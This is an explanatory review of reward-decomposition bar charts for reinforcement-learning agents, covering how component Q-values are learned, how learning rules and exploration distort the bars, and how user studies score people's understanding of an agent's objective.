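# Reward-decomposition explanations and how well people understand what an agent values

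## What reward bars show and what it means to understand an agent's objective

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to act in an environment. A rule called the reward function gives the agent points for what happens, and training adjusts the agent to collect as many points as it can over time. A reward-decomposition explanation is a bar chart that shows, for each action the agent could take, how many points of each kind the agent expects to receive afterward. Researchers have shown people these charts, asked them what the agent values, and checked whether their answers were correct. The central experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and whether their results suggest that the charts work depends largely on how one defines understanding.

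### One game and one number

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a game for their experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. In a simplified version, the agent commands a tank on a map whose four quarters contain forts and towns, some hostile and some friendly. On every turn, it must attack one quarter. The *state* is everything the agent observes about the map at that moment, such as each fort's location and remaining health. An *action* is an attack on a particular quarter. The *reward* is the points the agent receives on that turn. In the original game, the agent's first attack earned 21 points for damaging an enemy object and another 100 for destroying it, while the agent lost points for harming friends.

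A tank that grabbed the most points available each turn could play badly, because it carries its damage over to the next map. So the agent works with a longer sum, the *return*, which adds up the rewards of all later turns and counts distant ones for less. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

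where r_t is the reward at time t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Anderson and colleagues set γ to 0.9. At that setting 100 points now count as 100, the same points next turn count as 90, and a turn after that as 81.

The *Q-value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the agent's usual policy (its rule for choosing an action in each state). This expected return is an average over the ways the game could go. In practice, the agent uses a learned estimate of that average, often the output of a neural network. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

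Suppose an agent's Q-values are 70 for attacking quarter A and 60 for attacking quarter B. The agent will attack A, but the Q-values don't show why A is better. A might hold a weak enemy fort that will fall at once, or B might be too close to a friendly town. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues give the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. The car may be heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle, and the Q-value of swerving is a single number either way.

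### Splitting the number

Reward functions are often sums to begin with. Juozapaitis and colleagues point to an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward added up more than ten quantities, among them kills, deaths and net worth. Ordinarily the learning algorithm receives only the total. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate. The designer names a set of reward components, and for each component c the function R_c(s, a) gives the points of that kind alone, so that

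R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a).

Q-values split in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a),

where Q_c(s, a) is the discounted future reward of kind c that the agent expects after taking action a. The second equation follows from the first in a few lines, which van Seijen and colleagues write out for an agent that moves at random. A Q-value is the average of a discounted sum of rewards. Replace each reward by the sum of its components, and the one long sum becomes several shorter ones, one per component; the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so each shorter sum is a Q-value in its own right. The step works for any policy, provided every component assumes the same future behaviour. Some learning algorithms violate that proviso, and their bars can then mislead.

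Van Seijen and colleagues note that any reward function can be split into components in infinitely many ways, so the bars show only the distinctions the designer chose to make. If "harm to friends" covers both forts and towns, readers can't tell from the bars which of the two matters more.

Here are invented bars for the two attacks, with the difference between them in the last column.

| Reward component | Attack A | Attack B | A minus B |
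|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | +40 | +50 | −10 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | +60 | +20 | +40 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −30 | −10 | −20 |
| Total | 70 | 60 | +10 |

On a chart, each action would have two bars above the line and one below it. The totals are the same as before, but the bars show the trade-off between the actions. B is better on two of the three components, with more predicted damage to the enemy and less to friends. A is better only on destruction, but its 40-point lead there outweighs the 30 points it loses on the other two.

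If the agent's later behaviour stays fixed, its preference flips to B when the points for destroying a fort fall by more than a quarter, or when the penalty for harming friends rises to more than one and a half times its current size. So the agent does count friendly losses against an action, but in this state the penalty is too small to stop the attack. These thresholds are estimates for one state, and a retrained agent would also change what it does afterwards. The bars also differ from the reward weights, because the +60 combines the points for one destroyed fort with how likely, how soon and how often the agent expects to collect them.

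### From faster learning to explanation

Reward decomposition began as an engineering method. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a complex agent out of simpler subagents, each with its own reward function. Each subagent sends its Q-values for the possible actions to a central arbitrator, which picks the action whose Q-values have the largest sum. In some problems, each subagent needs only a small part of the state, which makes its task much smaller.

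van Seijen and colleagues had a similar aim fourteen years later. One of their test problems was a ten-by-ten grid with fruit on five of ten possible squares. They gave each of the ten squares its own component, and the agent learned faster than a standard one built on the same network, because the value of one piece of fruit depends on little besides the agent's position and whether that fruit is there. The same approach reached above-human scores in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Nobody in either project was trying to show the parts to a person.

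That changed in 2018, when Erwig, Fern and colleagues used the split to explain an agent's choices in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. Their agent also gathers fruit on a grid. It has up to 100 steps, and random lightning can kill it. Each fruit location is a component, and so is lightning. To explain why the agent moves right instead of up, they subtract one action's components from the other's, as in the last column of the table above, and call the result a reward difference explanation. In one state, four components favoured moving up, by a total of 0.20. The three components that most favoured moving right totalled 0.22, so a reader could ignore the rest. Erwig and colleagues call the shortest list of components that outweighs the opposing ones a minimal sufficient explanation. In the great majority of the comparisons they computed, it held a single component.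 For the two attacks in the table, it would hold only "enemy fort destroyed".

Juozapaitis and colleagues extended the method in 2019 with case studies for specialists and a learning algorithm meant to produce trustworthy components. Anderson and colleagues trace the use of reward decomposition for explanation to Erwig's group, while Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, cite Juozapaitis. The Erwig and Juozapaitis papers share three authors, so the difference matters little. Septon and colleagues also describe the method as a *local* explanation, one that concerns a single decision. To learn what the agent values in general, a person has to combine explanations of many decisions or get help from another display. Researchers increasingly pair reward decomposition with other methods of explanation,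 and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several works that do so.

### Describing, predicting and feeling sure

Judging whether reward bars work depends on what they are supposed to change in the reader. This is usually called the reader's *mental model*, meaning what a person believes about how the agent decides and what it values. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), a measurement guide that Anderson and colleagues drew on, defines it as the user's understanding of the system. Researchers can't inspect a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say and do, and different tasks reveal different parts of it.

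One way to test whether people understand an agent is to have them describe it. Anderson and colleagues ended each session by asking participants to describe the steps in the agent's method, then compared the answers with how the agent worked. In narrower versions, people pick the agent's goal from a list or name its top priorities. Another way is to show people a state, ask them what the agent will do next, and compare their prediction with its actual move.

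Anderson and colleagues hold that a good mental model lets a person understand the agent's behaviour, and a very good one lets the person predict it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, accept that predictions are easy to check. But they argue that the next action may also be easy to guess, and that in a task of hundreds or thousands of steps it reveals little about what the agent is working towards. They seem right. In the tank game, someone who always answers "the weakest enemy fort" might do well without any idea of how the agent weighs friendly losses. A person could also know all three priorities in the table and still predict the wrong attack, because A and B are only ten points apart and that sum is hard to do reliably by eye.

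*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can know what an agent will do next without understanding its goal. The researchers trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on four different reward functions, one of which rewarded the agent for losing its life quickly, and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. People who read an explanation that stated the agent's next action named the right goal 28.7% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. With a video of the agent's decisions from a similar moment in its training, they were right 53.0% of the time. The explanation most similar to reward bars, a display of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, reached 34.9%. That display split future reward by time but combined the different kinds of reward, so the result is little evidence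 about bars that split reward by kind and combine it over time.

Researchers also use rating scales to measure the feeling of understanding. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction with an explanation as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. They hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations lead to good mental models. If that held in general, a short questionnaire could replace a laborious test. But it did not hold in the Ms. Pac-Man study, where people's ratings of how well they understood an explanation had no correlation with how often they found the goal. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, the longer account of the tank experiment, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction when they contrast their prediction task with earlier robot research that asked people, yes or no, whether they understood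 the robot's objective. A "yes" shows that people are confident, which may help researchers learn whether they would put up with the display, but it doesn't show whether they have the objective right.

### When the objective is wrong

These differences matter most to someone who has to correct an agent. Suppose the tank's owner thinks attacking A was a mistake. Being able to predict the attack does not help the owner fix the problem, because the cause could be too large a reward for destroying forts or too small a penalty for hitting friends. Each requires a different change to the reward function, so an owner who is confident in the wrong diagnosis will make the wrong change.

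An agent can also behave well when its objective is flawed. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft, with 100 points for a safe landing and a loss of 100 for a crash. As is common, the reward function also included *shaping rewards*, extra points that guide learning, here for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. Two of their three algorithms produced agents that landed safely and consistently. Yet the bars showed that the shaping rewards drove almost every decision, and that the crash penalty had little influence even close to the ground. An observer who correctly predicted a safe landing would have missed this. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues proposed using the split as an aid while an agent is still being designed. They argued that standard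 methods give designers too little insight into why learning fails, and showed how to add the split to another broad class of learning algorithms.

People who teach robots also face the problem of understanding an agent's objective. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied a robot arm that learns its reward function from human demonstrations of carrying a mug across a table. If the demonstrations pass a laptop at varying distances, the robot cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was just busy keeping the mug upright. Twelve people gave corrective demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task, and after the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. After only watching, people often misidentified the feature that needed work, even though the experimenters had told everyone all four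 goals of the task beforehand.

Naming the feature also led to better learned rewards. On a normalised scale, the reward improved by 0.021, compared with declines of 0.018 with no guidance and 0.016 after watching the robot. But in the naming condition, the learning algorithm had information about which feature the person was attending to and gave the new demonstrations extra weight on that feature. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Participants' preferences would have been a poor guide to these results, since five liked the named feature best, five preferred to watch the robot, and two wanted no guidance.

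The study used sentences rather than bars and included only twelve people, but other work on teaching robots also finds that people often don't form an accurate mental model by watching. *Grounding Insight* (2026) re-examined 816 statements by people who had observed reinforcement learning agents. It found that they tended to equate visible success at the task with learning, so they thought a robot that failed an attempt had learned nothing. Such beliefs can be corrected. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot a puzzle game. People taught better when they received feedback on how well their intentions fitted the way the robot learns than when they received feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback.

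## Computing the components and reading them correctly

To produce reward bars, we name the components, log the reward for each one separately, learn a Q-function for each, and have the agent act on the sum. The choices at each step affect what the bars mean. The learning rule matters most, because charts that look the same can describe different futures if they were learned with different rules.

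### Naming and logging the components

The method needs a reward function that is a sum of terms, though MacGlashan and colleagues point out that each term can be as complicated as the designer likes. The designer has to decide how to divide the reward, and a division that helps an agent learn may be useless to a reader. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) report in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* that the Ms. Pac-Man agent of van Seijen and colleagues has hundreds of subtasks, far too many for a chart.

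Anderson and colleagues' tank agent had six components, one for damaging and one for destroying each of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. Even with these components, a reader can't tell from the labels which side a town belongs to. Septon and colleagues suggest that future work could ask users which kinds of reward they recognise and split the reward function to match.

Logging the reward components is a small change to the code. In Erwig and colleagues' fruit-gathering program, each step produces a list of labelled rewards, such as 2 points for the fruit at a particular location or −1 for lightning. The learning routine receives these one by one rather than as a single total.

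In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to read the code of an existing reward function, identify its meaningful parts and rewrite the function to return them separately. Other language models check the new code and help to repair it. The test case was a controller that keeps the water in two of four linked tanks at target levels. Its reward combines the squared error in each of the two tanks with a small penalty for abrupt changes to the pumps. The paper's accuracy figures cover other parts of the system, such as picking the right explanation tool for a question, so anyone who relies on the rewritten function should check that the parts add up to the original reward at every step. This check will catch faulty arithmetic but not misleading labels.

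### Learning a Q-function for each component

Erwig's and Anderson's groups both used decomposed SARSA, a learning rule that goes back to Russell and Zimdars. After taking action a in state s, the agent observes the next state s′ and picks its next action a′. For every component c, the rule then makes the update

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α (R_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)).

The last bracket is the *target*, which adds the points of kind c just received to the discounted estimate of those still to come. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the target.

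Suppose α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The tank attacks an enemy fort, and its current estimates for that attack are 40 for "enemy fort destroyed" and −30 for "friendly fort damaged". The attack destroys the fort and earns 100 points. For the tank's next attack, the corresponding estimates are 50 and −20. The target for destruction is 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 145, so that estimate rises from 40 to 50.5. The target for friendly damage is 0 + 0.9 × (−20) = −18, so that estimate rises from −30 to −28.8. Both updates use the same next action, which the agent chose using the total of the component estimates. If the estimates are stored in a table, the component updates add up to exactly the ordinary SARSA update for the total, so the split doesn't change what the agent learns to do.

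Most games have too many states for a table. Anderson and colleagues gave each component its own small neural network and trained the agent for 30,000 games. Septon and colleagues instead used a single network designed by van Seijen's group. Its lower layers process the state once, and a separate output section for each component, called a head, then computes that component's Q-values. Their driving agent had three heads and five possible actions, so the network produced fifteen Q-values, and the agent took the action whose three Q-values had the largest sum.

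Sharing layers can make learning harder. MacGlashan and colleagues split the reward in soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces, and tested the result on eight benchmark tasks. The simplest version did significantly worse than the original algorithm. They needed two changes to close the gap. One balances the conflicting adjustments that different components make to the shared layers. In image generation, however, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that separate heads beat a single head on all three rewards it tested.

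Soft actor-critic raises a labelling problem too. It gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and MacGlashan and colleagues treat this bonus as one more component. A chart has to include the bonus for the bars to add up to the agent's total, but then the bonus needs a label that ordinary users will understand.

### The future that a bar assumes

Every Q-value depends on an assumption about how the agent will act later, and the next action used in the target sets that assumption. The main options for choosing that action are listed below.

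| Learning rule | Next action in the target | What the bar for component c estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposed SARSA | The one the agent takes, including random exploration | Reward of kind c for an agent that keeps exploring |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | The one with the highest total | Reward of kind c for the trained agent |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | The one with the highest value for c alone | Reward of kind c if the agent pursued nothing else from the next step on |
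| Random-policy evaluation | An average over all actions | Reward of kind c if every later move were random |

Van Seijen and colleagues introduced the HRA rule along with the many-headed network. HRA computes each head's value using the next action that is best for that head's reward component, so bars on the same chart can be based on different next actions. When the best action differs between components, the total is too high because it includes rewards that the agent can't collect together.

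Laroche and colleagues show that this can stop an agent from ever collecting a reward. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can either wait a turn or take one of two prizes, each of which is worth 10 and ends the game. Taking a prize has a total of 10. Waiting gets a bar of 9 for each prize, because each bar assumes the agent will take that prize next turn, though it can take only one. The total for waiting is therefore 18, so the agent waits, faces the same numbers on the next turn, and never takes a prize. If both bars had assumed the same next action, the total for waiting would have been 9 and the agent would have taken a prize immediately.

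Juozapaitis and colleagues found a real case in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. Directly below a treasure, their HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ran out. Its bars for that move showed expected reward from both the treasure and some gold, but taking the treasure would have ended the episode, so the agent could not then have collected any gold. The grid was small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could compare the learned bars with the true values of each agent's policy. The errors for drQ and SARSA fell almost to zero, while HRA's remained large.

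Under drQ, the agent finds the action with the highest total value in s′ and uses that action in every component's target. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each component converges to its correct value for the best policy, provided the estimates are stored in a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They extended the rule to neural networks, but without a similar proof.

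These differences matter for the human studies because Septon and colleagues used HRA updates to train the Pacman and driving agents in their priority-ranking experiments. The bars their participants saw may therefore have overstated what the agents would collect. The researchers checked that the driving agent earned about as much reward as one trained without splitting the reward. This suggests that the split didn't hurt its driving, but it doesn't test whether its bars were accurate.

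Random-policy evaluation avoids the conflict between heads and worked best for van Seijen's fruit-gathering agent. However, its bars describe a player that moves at random after the first step. Laroche and colleagues found that agents trained this way were poor at collecting fruit near ghosts, because a random player is in much more danger near a ghost than a careful one.

### Mistakes the trained agent no longer makes

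During training, an agent has to act at random some of the time to learn what its options are worth. SARSA's target uses the action the agent takes next, even if that action is random, so its estimates include the reward lost to random moves. Researchers usually switch exploration off when they run the trained agent, but the bars still include that loss.

The effect can be large. Suppose 10% of moves in training are random, and one target in four is a friend worth −100. On each later step, the agent has a 2.5% chance of hitting the friend by accident, so it loses 2.5 points on average. With γ at 0.9, the discount factors for later steps sum to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The bar for friendly losses is therefore about −22.5, even if the attack harms no friend and the trained agent never attacks one. Someone who reads the bar as a plan will conclude that the agent expects to hit its friends and accepts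 the loss. Anderson and colleagues trained their tank agent with random moves falling from 90% to 10%, so its bars may be distorted in this way.

Exploring less would not solve the problem because, as Juozapaitis and colleagues explain, the chart also needs accurate values for actions the agent would normally reject, and the agent can learn those only by trying them. Comparing actions helps more. If the values of attacks A and B both include the same −22.5, subtracting one value from the other removes it. The amounts do not fully cancel if one attack keeps the tank alive longer, because a longer game leaves more time for accidents. The size of the problem also depends on the task. In the grid world, SARSA's bars were accurate even though 10% of moves stayed random.

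With a simulator, a researcher can measure the error directly by starting from the state in question, forcing the action, letting the trained agent continue without exploration, and adding up the discounted rewards of each kind. Kim and colleagues use simulation to compute the components themselves, so they can explain an existing agent without retraining it. They simulate only the most probable future, which is a reasonable shortcut for water tanks. In a game with chance events, a researcher would have to average over many runs.

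### Bar height, reward weight and influence

Even an accurate bar shows expected discounted reward, not the reward weight. For example, suppose an agent in a maze earns 1 point per pill and expects to eat a pill at every step. With γ at 0.9, its pill bar is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the agent also expects to catch a ghost worth 20 points twenty steps from now, the ghost bar is 20 × 0.9^20, or about 2.4. The pill bar is about four times as tall, although one ghost is worth as much as twenty pills. If the ghost were six steps away, its bar would be taller than the pill bar, with no change to the reward function.

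Septon and colleagues ran into this with a Pacman agent that concentrated on ordinary pills, which were worth the fewest points, because the maze held so many of them. They could not infer the agent's preferences from the point values, so they watched its Q-values and actions over several full games. A study that asks what an agent values most has to decide beforehand whether that means points per event or expected total, because the correct answer can depend on which is meant.

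Splitting the bars by time makes the difference visible. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) split the total by future time step, but left combining this with reward components to later work. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines the two, estimating how much reward of each kind the agent will receive at each step. Before discounting, the pills would appear as a steady row of ones and the ghost as a single spike of 20, so a reader could work out the weights. The chart is much bigger, though, because four components over twenty steps make eighty numbers for each action.

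Some implementations also keep the weights separate from the learned values. MacGlashan and colleagues can estimate each component without its weight and multiply by it afterwards, so they can change a weight during training. A chart should show the weighted values, or the bars won't add up to the total the agent uses.

A component with a tall bar may have no effect on the decision. If the agent will eat pills at the same rate whether it turns left or right, both turns have a pill bar of 10, and the pills can't explain the choice. MacGlashan and colleagues define a component's *influence* as the change in the agent's action that removing the component would cause. For attacks A and B, removing "enemy fort destroyed" turns A's lead of 10 into a deficit of 30, so the agent would choose B instead. Removing either of the other components leaves A ahead.

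A reward component's influence can change from moment to moment. In one run of a simulated walking robot, the reward for moving forward dominated until the robot was in danger of falling into a pit, when the penalty for falling dominated instead. Once the robot recovered its balance, the reward for moving forward dominated again.

### Minimal sufficient explanations

Erwig and colleagues proposed the shortest list of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, and in 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues added a list of critical disadvantages. When attack A was compared with attack B, the differences (A minus B) were −10 for enemy damage, +40 for enemy destruction and −20 for friendly damage. The disadvantages total −30, so the shortest list of advantages contains only enemy destruction.

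1. Add up the sizes of the disadvantages: d = 10 + 20 = 30.
2. Take advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds d. The +40 is enough, so the positive list is "enemy fort destroyed".
3. Add up the positive list without its smallest member, and call the result v. Here the list has one member, so v = 0.
4. Take disadvantages, largest first, until their combined size exceeds v. The −20 is enough, so the negative list is "friendly fort damaged".

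The negative list shows why every item on the positive list is necessary. This is easier to see with two advantages, such as +25 and +15, against the same disadvantages of 10 and 20. Neither advantage alone outweighs the total disadvantage of 30, so both go on the positive list. Without the +15, v is 25, and only the two disadvantages together exceed that, so both go on the negative list. The explanation then contains all four components and is no shorter than the full list.

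In the tank example, the explanation does get shorter, since it leaves out the −10. But the reader sees +40 against −20, which suggests a margin of 20 when A's true lead is 10. The short version gives the deciding reason but makes the decision look less close than it was. Someone who needs to know how easily the agent might have chosen otherwise should see all the differences, or at least the totals.

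Programmers should also separately handle the case where an action is better on every component. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe both lists as empty in this case, but if their formula is taken literally, the positive list would need one member, because it must add up to strictly more than d, which is 0 here. No valid negative list would exist.

### Whether acting on the bars makes them faithful

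An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the decision. Septon and colleagues argue that reward bars are more faithful than saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input to which the agent's output is most sensitive. Researchers compute saliency maps after training, and the maps may misrepresent what the agent learned. Reward bars show the decomposed values that the agent uses to choose its actions.

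That is true of an agent that always takes the action with the highest total. The bars add up to that total, so they fully account for the choice between actions, and a large enough change in them would change what the agent does. But this is also true of the HRA agent stuck at the wall. Imaginary gold caused its behaviour, and a chart of accurate values would have hidden that cause. The bars correctly showed why the agent acted as it did, even though their predictions were wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly warn that value estimates represent an agent's beliefs, not ground truth.

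They also show how to find such errors by comparing each component's predictions with the rewards the agent later receives. In their simulated spacecraft, the predictions for the landing reward were wrong near the end of an episode. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the reward, and the agent's input didn't show how much time had passed since touchdown. Adding a timer to the input made the predictions much more accurate.

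Checking the components' signs is even simpler. The same agent sometimes predicted a positive value for crashing, which can only lose points. Juozapaitis and colleagues found huge positive values for penalties in their HRA agent and traced them to the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network during training. It produced small positive errors early on, which later updates amplified. Neither problem would have been visible in a single Q-value.

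Some descriptions of the method overstate what it guarantees. The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) presents the convergence of drQ as "ensuring accurate explanations". The convergence proof applies to tabular learning, but Anderson's and Septon's participants saw bars from neural networks trained with other rules. Even perfect convergence wouldn't stop a reader from mistaking a bar's height for a reward weight.

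The faithfulness argument is weaker for many newer agents, because they don't choose by adding up components. An actor-critic agent has one network, the actor, that picks actions, and another, the critic, whose value estimates guide the actor's training. The agent can act without consulting the critic at all. Several recent robots have split critics, which researchers adopted to improve learning, and their training rules complicate the simple sum further:

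- *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses separate critics for locomotion, manipulation and foot contact. It normalises their signals before adding them, so a component's size in points is not its contribution to training.
- *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) ranks its objectives. When two of them pull the policy in opposing directions, it removes the conflicting part of the lower-ranked one's pull.
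- *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) has one head for the task and one for grasping, and trains separate controllers for the arm and the gripper on weighted combinations of the two.

The two robots from 2025 also have critics that estimate the value of each state rather than each action, so they can't directly supply side-by-side bars for two actions. A researcher could still estimate those bars by simulation to show what is likely to follow from each action, but the agent would not have chosen by comparing them.

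## Turning people's answers into a score

Accurate bars help only if people draw correct conclusions from them. To compare displays, researchers use a *mental-model score*, which measures how closely a person's stated beliefs or predictions match the agent. They have asked people to describe the agent, predict its behaviour, rank reward components, or pick features from a list. They have also proposed asking people to choose the best of several *trajectories* (single runs of states and actions) or to demonstrate the best behaviour themselves. Some of the scoring formulas behave in ways that can't be seen from the published numbers.

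### Free descriptions and the Oregon State rubric

An open question, like the one Anderson and colleagues asked after the tank agent's 14 decisions, gives the fewest hints. People had to come up with the ideas themselves, so their answers could contain mistakes that no researcher would have thought to list. One such mistake was the belief that enemy forts in other quarters threatened the tank, although those forts did nothing.

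The drawback is that leaving something out looks the same as not knowing it. Only 46 of the 124 participants wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score. The score was on everyone's screen, so some of the others may have known this but thought it too obvious to mention.

The Oregon State University team scored the descriptions with a rubric. Four basic ideas are worth 25 points each, so an answer with only those ideas can score 100. The fourth idea, that the agent prefers large and healthy targets, has two halves.

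| What the answer says about the agent | Points |
|---|---|
| It follows a consistent rule | +25 |
| It tries to maximise its score | +25 |
| It attacks enemies rather than friends | +25 |
| It prefers large forts to small ones | +12.5 |
| It prefers targets with more health | +12.5 |
| It passes over enemy tanks, or does little to save its allies | +10 |
| It is too worried about what will happen if it survives for long | +10 |
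| It thinks ahead; it turns reckless when about to die; it may die before it has to pay for lost allies | +5 each |
| It has some aim other than score; it protects its own tank | −15 each |
| It protects its allies; it picks off weak targets; various other misconceptions | −5 each |
| Only particular decisions, with no general rule | −2 |

Here is an invented answer: "The AI always follows the same rule. It goes for enemies, not friends, and big forts before small ones, because it wants the highest score. It plans ahead for the next maps. It also tries to keep its own tank alive." The answer earns full marks for consistency, score and enemies, half marks for the fourth idea, and a bonus for thinking ahead. The last sentence is wrong and costs 15 points:

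25 + 25 + 25 + 12.5 + 5 − 15 = 77.5.

Another person might get the same basic ideas right, say nothing about planning or the tank, and wrongly believe that the agent protects its allies and picks off weak targets. That answer also scores 77.5. The two people need different corrections, so a study should report how often people mentioned each idea as well as the total scores.

A larger problem is that people can earn much of the score with common sense. The answer "It always attacks enemies to get the most points" is worth 75, and anyone who knew the rules could have written it. None of the four basic ideas concerns how heavily the agent weighs friendly losses against destroyed forts, which is what reward bars are supposed to show. The rubric measures whether people know how the agent works in general, so a high score is only weak evidence that they understand its reward function.

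One of the bonuses may also favour people who saw the bars. The agent's "worry" about surviving is a distortion of the Q-values caused by SARSA's random exploration, and it appears mainly as large negative bars for harm to friends. Anderson and colleagues tried several other values for the bonuses and deductions and found little effect on how the groups compared. This is reassuring about those small weights, but most of the score comes from the four large ones.

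### Coders and the source of the truth

Someone has to decide whether a sentence like "it goes for the big guys" counts as a preference for large forts. This is called *coding*, and researchers usually check it by having two people code the same answers independently. In the tank study, two researchers did this for 20% of the answers, using 18 codes, and agreed 90.2% of the time. One of them then coded the rest alone.

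A percentage like this depends on what counts as agreement. Suppose one coder marks an answer for consistency, score and enemies, and the other marks the same three plus large forts. They agree on 17 of the 18 codes, or 94%, but 14 of those 17 are codes that both left blank. The Jaccard measure excludes those blanks and divides the number of codes both coders marked by the number that either marked, giving 3/4, or 75%. Anderson and colleagues cite the same reference for their 90.2% as for a later figure that they call Jaccard agreement, so the 90.2% probably uses this stricter measure too.

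High agreement means that the coders read answers the same way, but they could still share a mistaken view of the agent. Six researchers, two of whom had designed the agent, drew up the first version of the codes, and the four basic ideas described what the designers wanted the agent to do. The trained agent did not always behave that way. At one decision, a participant correctly predicted the attack by reasoning that the target had the lowest health of any enemy. If the participant had described this as the agent's general rule, the answer would have lost 5 points for saying that the agent attacks weak targets and missed the 12.5 points for saying that it prefers healthy ones.

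The rubric may still describe the agent's general tendency correctly. A researcher can check by counting, over many games, how often the agent attacks the healthier of two similar targets. This check matters more for reward decomposition than for most displays, because people use reward decomposition partly to find where an agent differs from what its designer intended. A rubric based on the designer's intentions would take points away from participants who notice such a difference.

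### Predicting the next action

Researchers can score predictions without coders. Anderson and colleagues showed people each map before the agent moved, asked them to click on the object the agent would attack, and gave one point for a correct click and none for a wrong one. They showed the explanation of that decision only after the click, so people had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions to a new one.

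Gyevnar and Towers point out weaknesses in using prediction to measure what people know about the agent's objective. The scoring is also coarse. In the invented example from the first section, attacks A and B have Q-values of 70 and 60, so the agent chooses A. Someone who predicts B gets zero, the same as someone who predicts an attack on a friendly town that the agent values at −100. A researcher who has the Q-values could also report how far the predicted action's value falls below the chosen action's, which would be 10 points for B and 170 for the friendly town.

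### Ranking components and picking features

Ranking questions directly test whether people understand an agent's objective. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) trained driving agents that earned points for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane, then asked people to rank each agent's preferences. The answers are easy to mark once the researchers decide whether the correct ranking depends on points per event or expected total points.

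However, a ranking doesn't show how far apart the rewards are. Septon and colleagues trained several driving agents, one of which earned 8 points for being in the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. Rewards of 8, 7 and 1 would produce the same ranking, but an agent with those rewards would give up the right-most lane much more readily.

Ranking questions also reveal which components exist. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed a harder version, in which people have to pick out the features the agent uses from a longer list and say how much each matters. It was one of four assessments they designed for reward functions that are weighted sums of features. Another was a free description, which coders turn into a set of features and pairwise rankings.

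Both of these assessments use the same formula. Let H be everything the person said, counting each feature as one item and each ranking of two features as another, and let R be the corresponding set for the agent. The score is

overlap = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|,

that is, the number of items in both sets divided by the number of different items in either. Suppose the agent uses features A, B and C and values them in that order. R then has six items, the three features and the rankings A > B, A > C and B > C. Here are the scores for some possible answers.

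| The person's answer | Shared items | All items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, with A > B | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| A and B, with no ranking | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| A and B, with B > A | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |
| A, B and C, in exactly the wrong order | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| A, B and an irrelevant feature D, in that order | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |

Some of these results make sense. A wrong ranking scores less than no ranking, and ticking extra features lowers the score, so people can't do well by choosing everything. But a person who exactly reverses the agent's priorities scores the same as one who knows two of the features and doesn't rank them. In the last row, A > D and B > D count as errors even though the agent cares more about A and B than about D, which it ignores.

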